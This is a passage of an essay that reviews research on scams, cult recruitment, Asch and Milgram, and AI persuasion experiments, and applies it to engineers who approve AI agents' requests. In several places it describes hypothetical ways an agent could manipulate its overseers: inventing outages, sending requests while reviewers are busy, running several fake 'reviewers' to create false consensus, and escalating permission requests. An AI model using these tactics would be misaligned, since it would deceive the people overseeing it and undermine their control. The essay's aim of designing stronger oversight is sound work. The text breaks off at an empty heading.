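Self-selection is a serious problem in this survey. The researchers emailed more than 90,000 people, and fewer than 2% gave usable answers. The median loss in the survey was $600, compared with $152 in Scam Tracker's own report for 2018, and the researchers suspected that people with larger losses had more reason to reply. The 23% is therefore a poor estimate of how often scams succeed. Comparisons between groups within the survey are more useful, though the same bias can distort them.

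### Time pressure and hindsight

DeLiema and colleagues asked everyone who had engaged to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Those who lost money agreed more strongly that they had been under time pressure, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

But the people who lost money also agreed more strongly that the fraudster had seemed official, that they had felt intimidated, that they deserved a reward and that they wanted to make good on past mistakes. Fraudsters may well use all of these tactics at once. Or people who have lost money may search their memories for reasons and find more of every kind. The respondents had plenty of time to do this, because they answered in August 2018 about scams they had reported as long ago as 2015.

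The direction of cause is also uncertain. People who stayed on the line may have felt more time pressure because they heard more about the deadline, and the same problem applies to the "anticipation" words that DeLiema and Witt counted in complaints.

Among survey respondents who engaged with the fraudster but kept their money, 71% said that something had felt wrong. Only 26% had researched the offer, and 16% had checked the fraudster's background. The researchers did not ask victims this question, so the survey doesn't show how many of them felt the same unease and paid anyway. Unease is probably a weaker defence against an AI agent, because one misleading request may look just like the many honest ones before it.

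Knowing about a scam beforehand was more strongly associated with whether people lost money than most other factors were. Of those who had already heard of the scam, 9% lost money, compared with 34% of those who had not. Hindsight may explain some of that gap, because people who spotted the fraud can easily believe they knew about it all along. The gap is still a reason to show overseers real examples of misleading requests.

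### Having nobody to ask, and not asking

Among people who engaged with an offer, those who had nobody to discuss it with were more likely to lose money, as were those who had somebody but chose not to discuss it. An overseer could be in either position. A consultation channel helps an engineer who has nobody to ask, but it helps one who chooses not to ask only if the rules make asking compulsory.

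DeLiema, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Does One Size Fit All*, reanalysed 1,375 of the responses by type of scam. Having nobody to consult was associated with losing money in threat-based scams and purchase scams, while choosing not to consult anyone was associated with losing money in scams that promised an opportunity, such as a prize or a job. One possible reason is that people like to keep good news to themselves. Researchers who interviewed repeat victims and their families for the FINRA Foundation's *Addressing the Challenge of Chronic Fraud Victimization* (2021) found that many victims kept the scam private, at least at first, because they wanted to surprise their loved ones, and that relatives rarely had a chance to step in.

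Sometimes a person means to check with someone else but never does. Lyla, one of the victims in the Which? interviews, received messages about an investment from her sister's number, which a fraudster had hacked. She kept meaning to phone her sister, but she was working 12-hour shifts and forgot by the end of each one. She lost £3,000 and discovered the fraud only when she and her sister met in person several weeks later. Her long shifts kept her from checking, so the fraudster did not need to keep the sisters apart or set a tight deadline. An overworked reviewer could also mean to check an AI's claims with a colleague and forget.

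The difference in loneliness was smaller. In the 2019 survey, DeLiema and colleagues asked how often people felt left out, lacked companionship and felt isolated from others, and added the answers into a score from 3 to 9. People who had lost money averaged 4.5 and the others 4.0. A gap of that size would appear if half the victims had answered "some of the time" instead of "hardly ever" to one of the three questions.

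Also, the researchers measured loneliness after the scam, and a scam can make people lonely. In Gallup's survey, 73% of adults in affected households reported harm to their mental health or wellbeing. In the interviews with repeat victims, families' confusion turned almost instantly into hostility, which could permanently limit communication. The fraud may therefore have caused some of the half-point.

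### Victims identified from their post

Researchers can check self-reports by surveying people whom the authorities have independently identified as victims. American postal inspectors intercept envelopes addressed to fraudsters and return the payments, which gives them the senders' addresses. For *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors* (2024), DeLiema, Gao and colleagues wrote to 4,081 of these addresses, received 934 replies and analysed the 823 from people aged 60 and over.

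More than a third of them reported no fraud in the past year. Some had presumably forgotten, felt ashamed or still believed in the prize. Others may have answered correctly, because their payment was more than a year old or someone else in the household had sent it. Even so, the figure suggests that surveys can miss cases when they rely on people to know and admit that someone has deceived them. An engineer misled by an agent would have the same difficulty, and even an anonymous staff survey would miss any manipulation that nobody had noticed.

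Lonelier people in this group reported more fraud, with 46% more incidents for each additional point on a three-point loneliness scale. But living with others, seeing friends and family often, and asking trusted people for financial advice gave no detectable protection. The researchers suggest that victims may not mention the offer to people close to them, or may even have heard about it from them. When the researchers left out everyone with missing answers, people who asked for advice more frequently reported slightly more fraud, perhaps because people ask for advice once they are in trouble.

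The loneliness result did not hold for observed fraud. In *Self-Reported Fraud Versus Observed Victimization Incidents* (2024), DeLiema, Gao and colleagues compared what the 934 respondents reported with the number of fraudulent mailings the postal inspectors had seen them answer. Loneliness was associated only with self-reported fraud, and infrequent social contact only with the observed incidents. Lonely people may report more fraud, whether or not they experience more. The comparison is imperfect because the self-reports covered five kinds of fraud, while the inspectors saw only what came by post.

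In a study of 342 older Israelis, *Age Modifies the Interactive Effect of Loneliness and Social Support*, Weissberger (2024) found that the link between loneliness and vulnerability to financial exploitation was weaker among people who felt well supported. This suggests a benefit from having support, but Weissberger measured vulnerability with a questionnaire and did not observe actual losses.

These surveys provide stronger evidence that discussing a particular offer with someone protects people than that being sociable does. An engineer with a busy team chat may still approve an agent's request without mentioning it to anyone. A company would do better to check whether engineers consulted someone about the agent's most consequential requests than to ask whether they feel connected to their colleagues.

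### Why 51% is not the effect of an intervention

In the 2019 survey, 20% of the people who engaged with a fraudster said that an organisation had intervened or tried to, often through a bank teller or an employee of a money-transfer service. Of those who reported this, 51% avoided losing money, which DeLiema and colleagues call a promising finding.

In the survey, 57% of the people who engaged (30 of every 53) kept their money. Those who reported an intervention did slightly worse than the group as a whole.

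The people who reported an intervention were probably closer to paying than the others who engaged, so it would be equally wrong to conclude that interventions backfire. Tellers and cashiers usually meet a target just as the person is about to hand over money. Many of the others had dropped out long before then, without giving a cashier anything to notice.

The survey doesn't show how many of them would have paid if nobody had stepped in. Suppose a cashier questions 100 people who are buying gift cards, and 51 keep their money. The cashier saved 41 of them if 90 would otherwise have paid, but nobody if only 49 would have. The survey's 51% fits both cases. Memory may also distort the figure, because a customer who changed their mind after a casual question may not think of it as an intervention, while one who ignored a warning and lost $5,000 may remember it well.

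In the 2022 reanalysis, DeLiema and colleagues linked intervention to a lower risk of loss only in purchase scams. A company should be equally wary of its own figures. If engineers reject half of the agent requests that a second reviewer queries, the company learns little about the reviewer's effect until it knows what happens to similar requests that nobody queries.

### Interviews, forums and the case for real-time research

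Small interview studies can suggest explanations that later turn out to be wrong. For the FINRA Foundation's *Exposed To Scams* (2021), researchers interviewed 17 people, ten of whom had lost money. They proposed that certain beliefs made people easier to defraud, including the beliefs that the world is just and that individuals must comply with authority.

DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues (2025) tested these ideas on 3,087 people in another *Exposed to Scams* report. They found no link between losses and either a compliant attitude to authority or belief in a fair world. The people most convinced that the world is unfair were the most likely to report a loss (25%, compared with 17% of those least convinced). The researchers acknowledge that the experience may have changed people's views, so the belief may be a result of the loss rather than a cause.

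Sampling also matters. In the 2025 report's survey, 19% of respondents reported losing money to a scam in the previous 12 months, roughly three times Gallup's figure. The two surveys covered different years, asked different questions and chose respondents differently. Gallup drew its respondents at random from the population, while the 2025 report used an online sample balanced by quotas.

Studying what people write while a scam is still going on can reduce faulty recall. Chanenson, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *It didn't feel right but I needed a job so desperately*, analysed 405 Reddit posts from people seeking help with scams. Fraudsters who relied on fear flooded their targets with messages demanding urgent payment. One poster, who had studied cybersecurity, blamed a bad decision on urgency and fear rather than ignorance.

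The posts also show how seeking an outside check can fail. Many targets of fake debt collectors tried to verify the debt with a bank or government office and struggled to get an answer. Some people who approached the police or a payment platform were told to sort it out with the other party. In romance scams, targets rejected correct warnings from relatives. One woman refused to speak to her niece for days after the niece raised the subject. A consultation channel therefore has to reply before the overseer must decide, and whoever answers has to know enough to recognise the problem.

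These posters aren't typical of people targeted by scams, because anyone who asks strangers whether something is a scam already has doubts. Chanenson and colleagues also chose posts for variety, so the number of posts in each category doesn't show how common each tactic is.

In *The Scammers' Psychological Warfare* (2026), a review of fraud research, Hanoch, Wood and colleagues call on psychologists to work with other sectors against fraud. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the review, *To Fight Fraud, Psychological Scientists Issue a Call to Arms*, victims never report close to 90% of fraud cases. In a commentary on the review, Stanley and Smith argue that researchers should study scams in real time, because vulnerability changes as a scam unfolds and a fixed profile of an "at-risk" person doesn't capture that change. AI companies could follow this advice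 by studying the logs of their agents' messages.

### Eileen Barker's count of workshop guests

For coercive groups, the best-known count of how many people were targeted comes from Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics who studied the Unification Church. Outsiders called the church's members "Moonies" after its Korean founder, Sun Myung Moon. The church recruited people by inviting them to residential weekends of lectures and then to longer courses. Many parents and journalists believed that these workshops brainwashed those who attended.

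For *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), Barker followed up more than 1,000 people who had attended a two-day workshop in the London area in 1979. About 10% joined the Unification Church, and 8% stayed for more than a week. Two years later, about 4% were still full-time members.

Barker argued that the technique could not be irresistible, because nine out of ten guests resisted it. She also compared members with guests who had not joined and with people who had no connection to the Church. The most suggestible guests tended either not to join or to leave soon after joining, whereas they should have become members if the workshops worked by overpowering weak people. Barker concluded that most recruits had made a choice, meaning that they could still draw on their own experience and values and could imagine doing something else.

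Barker counted who attended and who stayed, so her figures don't depend on former members' recall or explanations. The guests were still self-selected, because they had already accepted an invitation, and the Church's success rate among everyone it approached was much lower. Barker also depended on the Church's cooperation, and critics objected that it had paid for her to attend some of its conferences. The Church was accused of brainwashing, so it had reason to welcome her evidence that most guests went home.

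A low joining rate does not prove that isolation had little effect, either. Ten per cent is high for a decision to give up a job and a home. Nobody gave the same lectures to similar people who spent each evening with their friends, so there is no way to tell how many would have joined without the residential setting. The 51% is uninformative because it lacks the same comparison.

A smaller American study comes closer to testing isolation. The psychiatrist Marc Galanter gave questionnaires to 104 guests during Unification Church workshops, before anyone knew who would join. The nine who eventually joined had weaker ties to people outside the group than guests who stayed for a long time but then dropped out. Joining could not have caused this difference, because Galanter measured the ties first. But nine people is a very small sample, and those with weak outside ties may have differed in other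 ways.

### The dispute over "brainwashing"

Barker's figures became central evidence in a dispute that had already reached the courts. Margaret Singer, an American clinical psychologist who testified for former members, drew on Lifton's work on Chinese prisons to argue that some groups used deception, isolation and social pressure to gradually take control of people. Most sociologists of religion disagreed. In 1987, a board of the American Psychological Association declined to endorse a report by a task force that Singer chaired, saying the report lacked scientific rigour.

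The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki made the best case for the other side in the late 1990s. He accepted that most guests leave but thought this irrelevant, because he used "brainwashing" to mean a way of keeping members, not recruiting them. Intense indoctrination takes a lot of effort, so a group has no reason to use it on weekend visitors. It concentrates on people who are already committed and gradually raises what Zablocki called their exit costs. A member who has given up outside friends, savings and any independent way of judging the group's claims may find leaving almost unthinkable, even if nobody would physically stop them.

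On this view, isolation has its strongest effect after the period that Barker's joining figures cover. Her figures on staying count partly against this, since more than half of those who joined had left within two years, mostly of their own accord. Zablocki could reply that the people who matter are those who remained. The figures are consistent with both positions, which differ on whether long-term members stay because they want to or because they can no longer imagine leaving.

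Former members' accounts do not settle this. Stuart Wright, another sociologist, interviewed 45 people who had left such groups voluntarily, and fewer than one in ten said they had been brainwashed. Other researchers found that the claim was more common among people who had been through "deprogramming", in which relatives hired someone to talk them out of their beliefs, sometimes by force. Deprogrammers may have helped these people see what had happened to them, or may have given them the idea that they had been brainwashed. Neither group includes people who never left.

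Zablocki's argument fits AI oversight better than the weekend workshops do. An engineer who has worked with an agent for a year is more like an established member than a first-time guest, and exit costs can build up without any intention to manipulate. The team may have stopped keeping its own notes on the payment system, and the colleague who used to run it may have moved elsewhere. If stopping the agent for a day would halt the team's work, the engineer has a reason to keep approving its requests, even when the case for each one is weak.

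## Laboratory experiments on time pressure and on having an ally

Unlike case reports and surveys, laboratory experiments can separate the effect of a deadline from that of the threats and secrecy that come with it, because researchers vary one tactic at a time.

### Spotting phishing emails in a hurry

Much of the experimental work on urgency and deception concerns phishing, in which fraudsters send emails that appear to come from a bank, shop or employer. In *Email fraud*, Jones, Towse and colleagues (2019) asked 224 students and staff to judge 36 emails, half of them phishing. They gave some participants only five minutes for the whole task, or about eight seconds an email. The others worked at their own pace and took 10 to 15 minutes.

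The researchers measured accuracy with d′ (d-prime), which combines how often a person recognises phishing emails with how often they mistake genuine ones for phishing. Someone who guesses scores zero. The hurried group averaged 1.00 and the unhurried group 1.19. For someone who favours neither answer, those scores correspond to judging about 69% and 72% of the emails correctly, so the deadline had a small effect, adding roughly one mistake in every 36 emails. Overall, participants misjudged nearly a third of the emails, and they would have made most of those mistakes without a deadline.

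Sturman, Valenzuela and colleagues (2023), in *The role of cue utilization in the detection of phishing emails*, also found that people were better at distinguishing phishing emails from genuine ones under less time pressure. They ran two experiments with 191 participants each. In one, the participants did not know that the study was about phishing, which is closer to how people encounter deceptive messages at work. People who were good at picking up telling features did better in both experiments, but when they didn't know what the study was about, they also tended to be too suspicious.

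If hurried people rely on a few obvious cues, a deadline should do the most harm when those cues are missing. Lyu, Gao and Zhang (2025) tested something close to this in *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility*, using short scenarios adapted from real cases. Time pressure made people more susceptible to fraud that threatened a loss but had no significant effect on their susceptibility to fraud that promised a gain. The researchers' explanation is that people quickly recognize an offer that looks too good to be true but take longer to see through a threatened loss. They wrote only four fraudulent scenarios of each kind, so the difference may partly reflect those particular texts. The result is still worrying for oversight, because an AI agent seeking quick approval is more likely to warn an engineer about an outage than to promise a prize.

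Extra time does not always help. In *Cue utilization phishing feature and phishing email detection*, a study of 127 psychology students, those who spent longer on each email were better at identifying suspicious features but no better at detecting phishing emails. Rajagulasingam and Taylor (2021), in *The roles of self-control, need for cognition, impulsivity and viewing time*, found that students who looked at emails for longer judged them more accurately. The correlations were between 0.25 and 0.29, so viewing time accounted for at most about 8% of the variation in accuracy. All 122 students had the same limit of 14 seconds per email, and those who chose to use more of it may have been more careful to begin with.

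In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, the researchers set the deadline and applied it equally to genuine and fraudulent emails. A fraudster puts the deadline in the message itself, where it can frighten the target but can also alert them to the fraud. The experiment therefore measured the effect of having little time, which is only part of the effect of manufactured urgency.

People at work are often short of time already. *The impact of time pressure on cybersecurity behaviour*, a systematic review (Chowdhury, Adam and Skinner, 2019), describes computer users who handle several tasks at once under deadlines, and whose security suffers from the mental load and stress. Multitasking can also weaken security without a deadline. *Why our brains miss red flags about phishing* (Lawson, 2025) describes experiments by Milena Head's team at McMaster University in which people became significantly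 worse at spotting suspicious messages when other tasks stretched them mentally. An agent that can choose when to send a request could wait until the engineer is busy with a real emergency, so it may not need to invent one.

### Offers that expire

In *Take it or leave it*, Sugden, Wang and Zizzo (2019) found, contrary to their expectation, that a tighter deadline made people accept fewer offers. They gave 209 people, mostly students, 30 shopping tasks each. In every task, six prices appeared on a screen one after another, and participants kept whatever they saved from a fixed budget. In half of the tasks, one of the first three offers expired after 4 or 12 seconds, before the next price appeared.

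To compare the two deadlines fairly, the researchers estimated how often people accepted when accepting and refusing were worth the same on average, which was 55% of the time with four seconds and 69% with 12. The result surprised them enough that they ran a second experiment with 136 new participants. People again tended to accept more often when they had longer, accepting 52% of the time with four seconds, 55% with eight, 70% with 12 and 61% with 18.

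With only two seconds, acceptance fell to 32%, mostly because many participants were apparently still thinking when the offer disappeared, and the program counted their silence as a refusal. How a system treats silence also matters a great deal in oversight. An agent that sets an impossibly short deadline will get what it wants if the system goes ahead unless somebody objects, but not if the request lapses when the engineer fails to answer.

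In a statement from the University of East Anglia, Sugden said expiring offers benefit a firm mainly because customers cannot compare its offer with others on the market. On this account, a deadline works largely by isolating customers from outside checks. Sugden and colleagues doubt that sellers gain by muddling customers' thinking. Even with four seconds, participants responded sensibly to the prices they had seen.

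The experiment supports this account only indirectly. Neither the participants with 12 seconds nor those with four could see the later prices, so the extra time brought no new information. The researchers suspect that participants with more time instead grew more attracted to an offer that was certain and visible. Results from 12 seconds can't be extrapolated to a day, but they count against assuming that a person who gets more time will use it to say no. An engineer who waits without consulting anyone may become more comfortable with the request.

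Earlier experiments on expiring offers conflict. Sugden and colleagues describe one in which buyers turned down expiring offers more often than a computer program that calculated the best choice did, and another in which people accepted them too readily, though many seem to have misunderstood the rules. In a third, participants who could punish the person making the offer tended to do so when that person had set a deadline. Hurrying people can evidently annoy them, which is a disadvantage for any persuader who has to deal with them again.

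### Buying without believing

Deadlines and emergencies also agitate people. Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues (2017), in *Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults*, tested whether agitation alone makes misleading claims more persuasive. They had 116 people aged 65 to 85 and 115 aged 30 to 40 play a rigged reaction game. Some participants lost a large sum and then gradually won money to the sound of applause, others won and then gradually lost to the sound of booing, and a comparison group played for very little money. After each round, everyone rated an advertisement that the Federal Trade Commission had found misleading.

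Both the excited and the upset participants were more willing to buy than the comparison group, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, but they did not find the advertisements significantly more believable. Older and younger adults reacted similarly. If this carries over to oversight, asking an agitated engineer "Do you believe the agent's explanation?" would not detect the problem, because agitation changes what the engineer is willing to do without changing what the engineer believes.

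The half-point result needs some caution because it comes from the 139 participants whose feelings changed as intended, and it shrank when the researchers included everyone. Choosing people by how they reacted partly undoes the benefit of random assignment, since people who react strongly to a game may differ in other ways. The participants also only said what they would buy if cost were no object.

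Kircanski and colleagues recommend putting off financial decisions until one has calmed down. This advice supports a mandatory delay, but they did not test one, and their data are mixed on whether it would help. In the group that mostly won, the excitement had worn off by the second half of the 35-minute session, so strong feelings can fade quickly. But among the 139, the researchers detected no difference between the two halves in how arousal affected willingness to buy.

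### Asch's experiments with one dissenting partner

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch showed small groups of male students a line and asked each student in turn which of three other lines matched its length. All but one student in each group worked for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they gave the same wrong answer before the real participant spoke. The 123 participants repeated the group's error about 37% of the time. People who judged the lines alone were wrong less than 1% of the time.

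Asch had created false corroboration, because the voices seemed independent but were all following one script. Participants facing a single person who gave wrong answers went along about 4% of the time. This rose to 14% with two such people and 32% with three, and adding more made little further difference. An AI system that can post under several names, or run several "reviewers", could easily produce three voices.

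Asch then gave some participants a partner who answered correctly, and their errors fell to about a quarter of the earlier rate. Errors also dropped, to 9%, when the partner chose a line that was even further from the truth than the group's answer.

Losing the partner undid much of this benefit. In one version, the partner sided with the participant for six rounds and then joined the majority, after which participants gave in about as often as if they had never had an ally. Errors rose less when the partner instead made an excuse and left the room. In multi-person review, an engineer may therefore be more likely to give in to the agent when a doubting colleague announces that it has convinced them than when that colleague has gone home.

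An ally could help by providing information or by making it less embarrassing to disagree. Asch's results point mainly to embarrassment. A partner who gives a wildly wrong answer provides no useful information about the line, but the participant is no longer the only one to disagree. When Asch let participants write their answers privately after hearing the group, errors fell to about a third of the usual rate. Vernon Allen and John Levine tested the two explanations more directly in 1971 by giving some participants a partner with very thick glasses who had just failed an eye test. This partner reduced conformity, but by less than one who could see properly, so information also plays a part.

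The easiest way for a company to apply these findings is probably to have each reviewer record a verdict before seeing anyone else's. This removes the embarrassment of disagreeing openly and keeps the reviewers' information separate, provided the agent has not briefed them all beforehand.

The conformity effect has replicated well, with exceptions. In 1996 Rod Bond and Peter Smith combined 133 experiments from 17 countries and found that conformity had declined in the United States since the 1950s and was higher in more collectivist countries. Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated the experiment with Swiss students in 2023 and got an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when they paid for correct answers. Low stakes therefore explain some of the conformity but not most of it.

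The most striking failure to replicate Asch's result came in 1980, when Stephen Perrin and Christopher Spencer tested British students of engineering, mathematics and chemistry and saw one conforming answer in 396 attempts. They later found conformity close to Asch's among young men on probation when the rest of the group were probation officers. Technical training may protect people from conforming, or the students may have resisted because, unlike the young men on probation, they had nothing to lose by disagreeing.

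Participants in Asch's experiments resisted the group on nearly two-thirds of the rounds, and about a quarter of them never gave in. Textbooks nonetheless often cite the experiments as proof that people blindly follow the group.

### Milgram's rebels and the experimenter on the telephone

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, studied pressure from a person in authority. In the early 1960s he had an experimenter tell participants to give a man in another room an electric shock whenever he made a mistake in a memory test, and to increase the voltage each time. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the standard version, 26 of 40 participants (65%) continued to the maximum of 450 volts, despite the man's screams and demands to stop.

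In one variation, the participant was joined by two others who secretly worked for Milgram. One refused to continue at 150 volts and the other at 210. Only four of 40 participants then went on to the highest voltage. The refusals may have shown participants that they could do the same and that nothing terrible would follow.

A single person's refusal may have much less effect. Jerry Burger repeated parts of Milgram's study in 2009, stopping at 150 volts for ethical reasons. In the basic version, 70% of participants were ready to go past that point, compared with 63% of those who had watched another person refuse at 90 volts, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Burger's rebel quit alone and early, before the man receiving the shocks had demanded to be let out, so participants may have thought the rebel was overreacting. Asch's rule that one ally is enough does not seem to hold everywhere.

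Disagreement between the people in charge curbed obedience even more than rebellious colleagues did. When Milgram had two experimenters give opposite orders, none of the 20 participants went to the end, and 18 stopped at the point where the experimenters began to disagree. A second reviewer may therefore help most if they have the authority to order a halt, not just to object.

Adding people can also increase compliance. When someone else pressed the switch and the participant only did a supporting task, 37 of 40 participants stayed until the end. Multi-person review may carry a similar risk, because each approver can see the decision as mainly somebody else's.

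Milgram also had the experimenter leave the room and give orders by telephone. Only nine of 40 participants gave the maximum shock. Some gave weaker shocks than instructed and told the experimenter they were following orders. One might hope that an AI would have as little influence over people as the experimenter had by telephone, since it has no body and usually communicates through text.

The Social Security callers controlled people by telephone for hours, which is a reason to doubt this. They could probably listen in, whereas Milgram's experimenter could not tell what was happening in the laboratory. Monitoring someone may matter more than being in the room with them. An AI agent can often see within seconds whether an engineer has approved its request, and can send another message if not.

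Researchers have raised serious objections to Milgram's work besides the distress it caused. Gina Perry, who studied the recordings and records, found that the experimenter often departed from the script to keep people going. She and her colleagues also reported in 2020 that many participants had doubted the shocks were real, and that those who believed in them were more likely to disobey. When Nick Haslam, Steve Loughnan and Perry pooled 21 of Milgram's conditions in 2014, they found that 43.6% of the 740 participants had obeyed fully, well below the famous 65%. But they confirmed that obedience was lower when colleagues pressed the participant to disobey and when the experimenter was further away. Doubts about the shocks are a bigger problem for the absolute figures than for these comparisons, unless some versions were much less convincing than others.

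### Which persuasion principles survive

Guides to manipulation often rely on the principles of influence popularised by the psychologist Robert Cialdini: social proof, authority, scarcity, commitment, reciprocity, liking and unity. Sceptics are largely right that the evidence for these principles is uneven, and that a frightening list of techniques makes people seem easier to manipulate than they are.

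Social proof, the tendency to follow what others do, has the best support. In a 2005 review of 125 experiments like Asch's, group pressure had an average effect of 0.89 standard deviations, while the deadline in the experiment by Jones and colleagues shifted accuracy by about 0.3. The outcomes differ too much for an exact comparison, but the experiments give more reason to worry about a false consensus than about a short deadline. The influence of authority also has support, with the reservations that apply to Milgram's experiments.

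Scarcity is the principle closest to manufactured urgency. A 2022 meta-analysis of 416 effects found that scarcity modestly increased people's intention to buy. The products were mostly ordinary goods in limited supply, so the finding is weak evidence of how an engineer would react to an invented outage.

The "foot-in-the-door" technique uses commitment by getting a person to agree to something small, which makes them more likely to agree to something larger. Meta-analyses put its correlation with compliance at 0.15 to 0.17, which explains 2% to 3% of the variation. In one of them, nearly half of the studies found no effect or the opposite effect. A series of small requests from an agent is probably more dangerous for the time it takes up than for any sense of commitment it creates.

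Experiments on reciprocity suggest that people feel less obliged to return a favour after a week. A related technique, "door-in-the-face", follows an outrageous request with a moderate one. When Oliver Genschow and colleagues repeated the original experiment in 2021, 51% of people agreed to the moderate request after refusing the outrageous one, compared with 34% of those who heard only the moderate one. An earlier meta-analysis found that the technique gets people to say yes but does not reliably get them to follow through. This limitation offers less protection in oversight than in charity fundraising. If an agent asks for control of the whole permissions file and then settles for one line, it needs only the engineer's approval because it can make the change itself.

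Flattery makes people like the flatterer, but it much less reliably gets the flatterer what they want. Unity, the sense of belonging to the same group, has had too little independent testing to judge whether it works.

### From students to trained overseers

Students judging emails for a prize draw are in a very different situation from an engineer approving changes to a payment system. Half of the emails in the experiment by Jones and colleagues were fraudulent, and the participants knew they were looking for fraud. Most requests from an AI agent are honest, and people tend to miss things they rarely see. The emails were also fixed, whereas a persuader who notices a doubt can address it, change the subject or try a different emergency. Such experiments therefore probably understate what a skilled persuader can do.

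Other differences could make these effects either stronger or weaker. An engineer who may lose their job over a bad approval has more reason to check than a student does, but also more to lose by causing a long outage. Asch's participants would never see the group again, while colleagues have to keep working together. That may make colleagues more reluctant to contradict one another, or they may trust each other enough to do so freely.

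Two experiments on American nurses at work more closely resemble oversight. In 1966 Charles Hofling and colleagues had an unfamiliar "doctor" telephone nurses on duty and ask them to give a patient twice the maximum dose printed on the label of an unfamiliar drug, which was actually a harmless substance. The caller said he would be there in ten minutes to sign the order but wanted the drug to have started working by then. He set a deadline and promised a check that would come too late, much as Ruth's caller did with her Monday appointment. Twenty-one of the 22 nurses were on their way to give the dose when the researchers stopped them.

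In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson ran a similar experiment with 18 nurses, and only two were prepared to give the overdose. This time the drug was Valium, which the nurses knew well, and they could consult colleagues. Both changes should have made it easier to recognise a dangerous order. But Rank and Jacobson made them together, and nurses may have become readier to question doctors in the intervening decade, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from having someone to ask.

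## Experiments in which AI tries to persuade people

The nurses in these experiments took orders from a human caller. Researchers have since had AI systems do the persuading and measured how much the systems influenced people.

*Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), a talk on work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes five ways to measure this ability. Researchers can check whether a model refuses to manipulate, let it talk to a simulated user, have experts try to provoke it, study logs of real use, or randomly assign real people to talk to it. The first two are the most common because they are cheap, but they measure only what the model writes. Gausen prefers randomised trials because influence also depends on the person, the length of the conversation and the setting.

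In Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments, Akbulut and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. They found manipulative cues in 22.3% of its replies to simulated users and 8.8% of its replies to real people. A company that tested its agent only on simulated engineers could similarly misjudge how often it would try to manipulate real ones.

### AI against champion debaters and fundraisers

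*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations with 6,923 people. In most conversations, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

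The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI beat them by 4.6 points. It beat professional canvassers from a fundraising firm by 5.9 points. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

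Forty-three of the debaters then had about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

In the last experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years, increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Participants were giving away real money, but at most £1 each, while an engineer who approves a bad change could lose their job.

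Opinions may also be a poor guide to actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects of AI conversations on political behaviour, but according to Hackenburg and colleagues, it also showed that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated. So a shift of 13 points on an opinion scale can't be used to estimate how many requests an overseer would wrongly approve.

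### Speed, volume and fading

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

The accuracy of the claims mattered surprisingly little. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

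A company could therefore limit how much an agent may write in support of a request. This would weaken the agent's case but not neutralise it, because the slowed-down AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion debater. Preventing a conversation between the agent and the engineer reviewing its request might also help. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), conversations with an AI were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single message from the same model. The engineer could read the request, then resolve any questions by asking a colleague or checking the system itself.

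When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. But in the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. A mandatory delay of a day or two is therefore probably too short for the engineer's conviction to reliably wear off, so it has to give somebody time to bring new information.

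In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 3,996 Americans. They instructed AI models to argue for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, but later corrections reversed the increase.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

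Most of these experiments put people in a conversation meant only to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested slower, less obvious persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

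The eight weeks of hidden argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

This is good evidence against the idea that an AI can slowly reshape people's opinions through asides. It also fits Tadepalli's argument in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that, although any political campaign can now use models that out-persuade experts in studies, there is no sign of comparable persuasion in the real world. An agent that occasionally disparages the security team may achieve very little.

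The result is less reassuring for oversight than for elections, though. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. But an engineer has to deal with an agent's requests, and each request is an open attempt to get a yes, so the 21-point conversation is the closer comparison for oversight.

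The participants could also hear about the policy from newspapers, friends and colleagues, so the experiment tested hidden influence without isolation. An engineer may hear about the payment system almost only from the agent, which can bring up a subject any number of times.

The hidden arguments appeared only when the subject came up, while the open conversation was entirely about that subject. The people given hidden arguments therefore probably heard less argument, and this may be why it had a weak effect, rather than because they didn't know its purpose.

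Small effects can also add up when an agent makes many requests. If hidden influence raised an engineer's approval rate by one percentage point, an agent that made 1,000 requests would get ten extra approvals, and whether that mattered would depend on what those requests allowed the agent to do.

### What concealment costs and what warnings do

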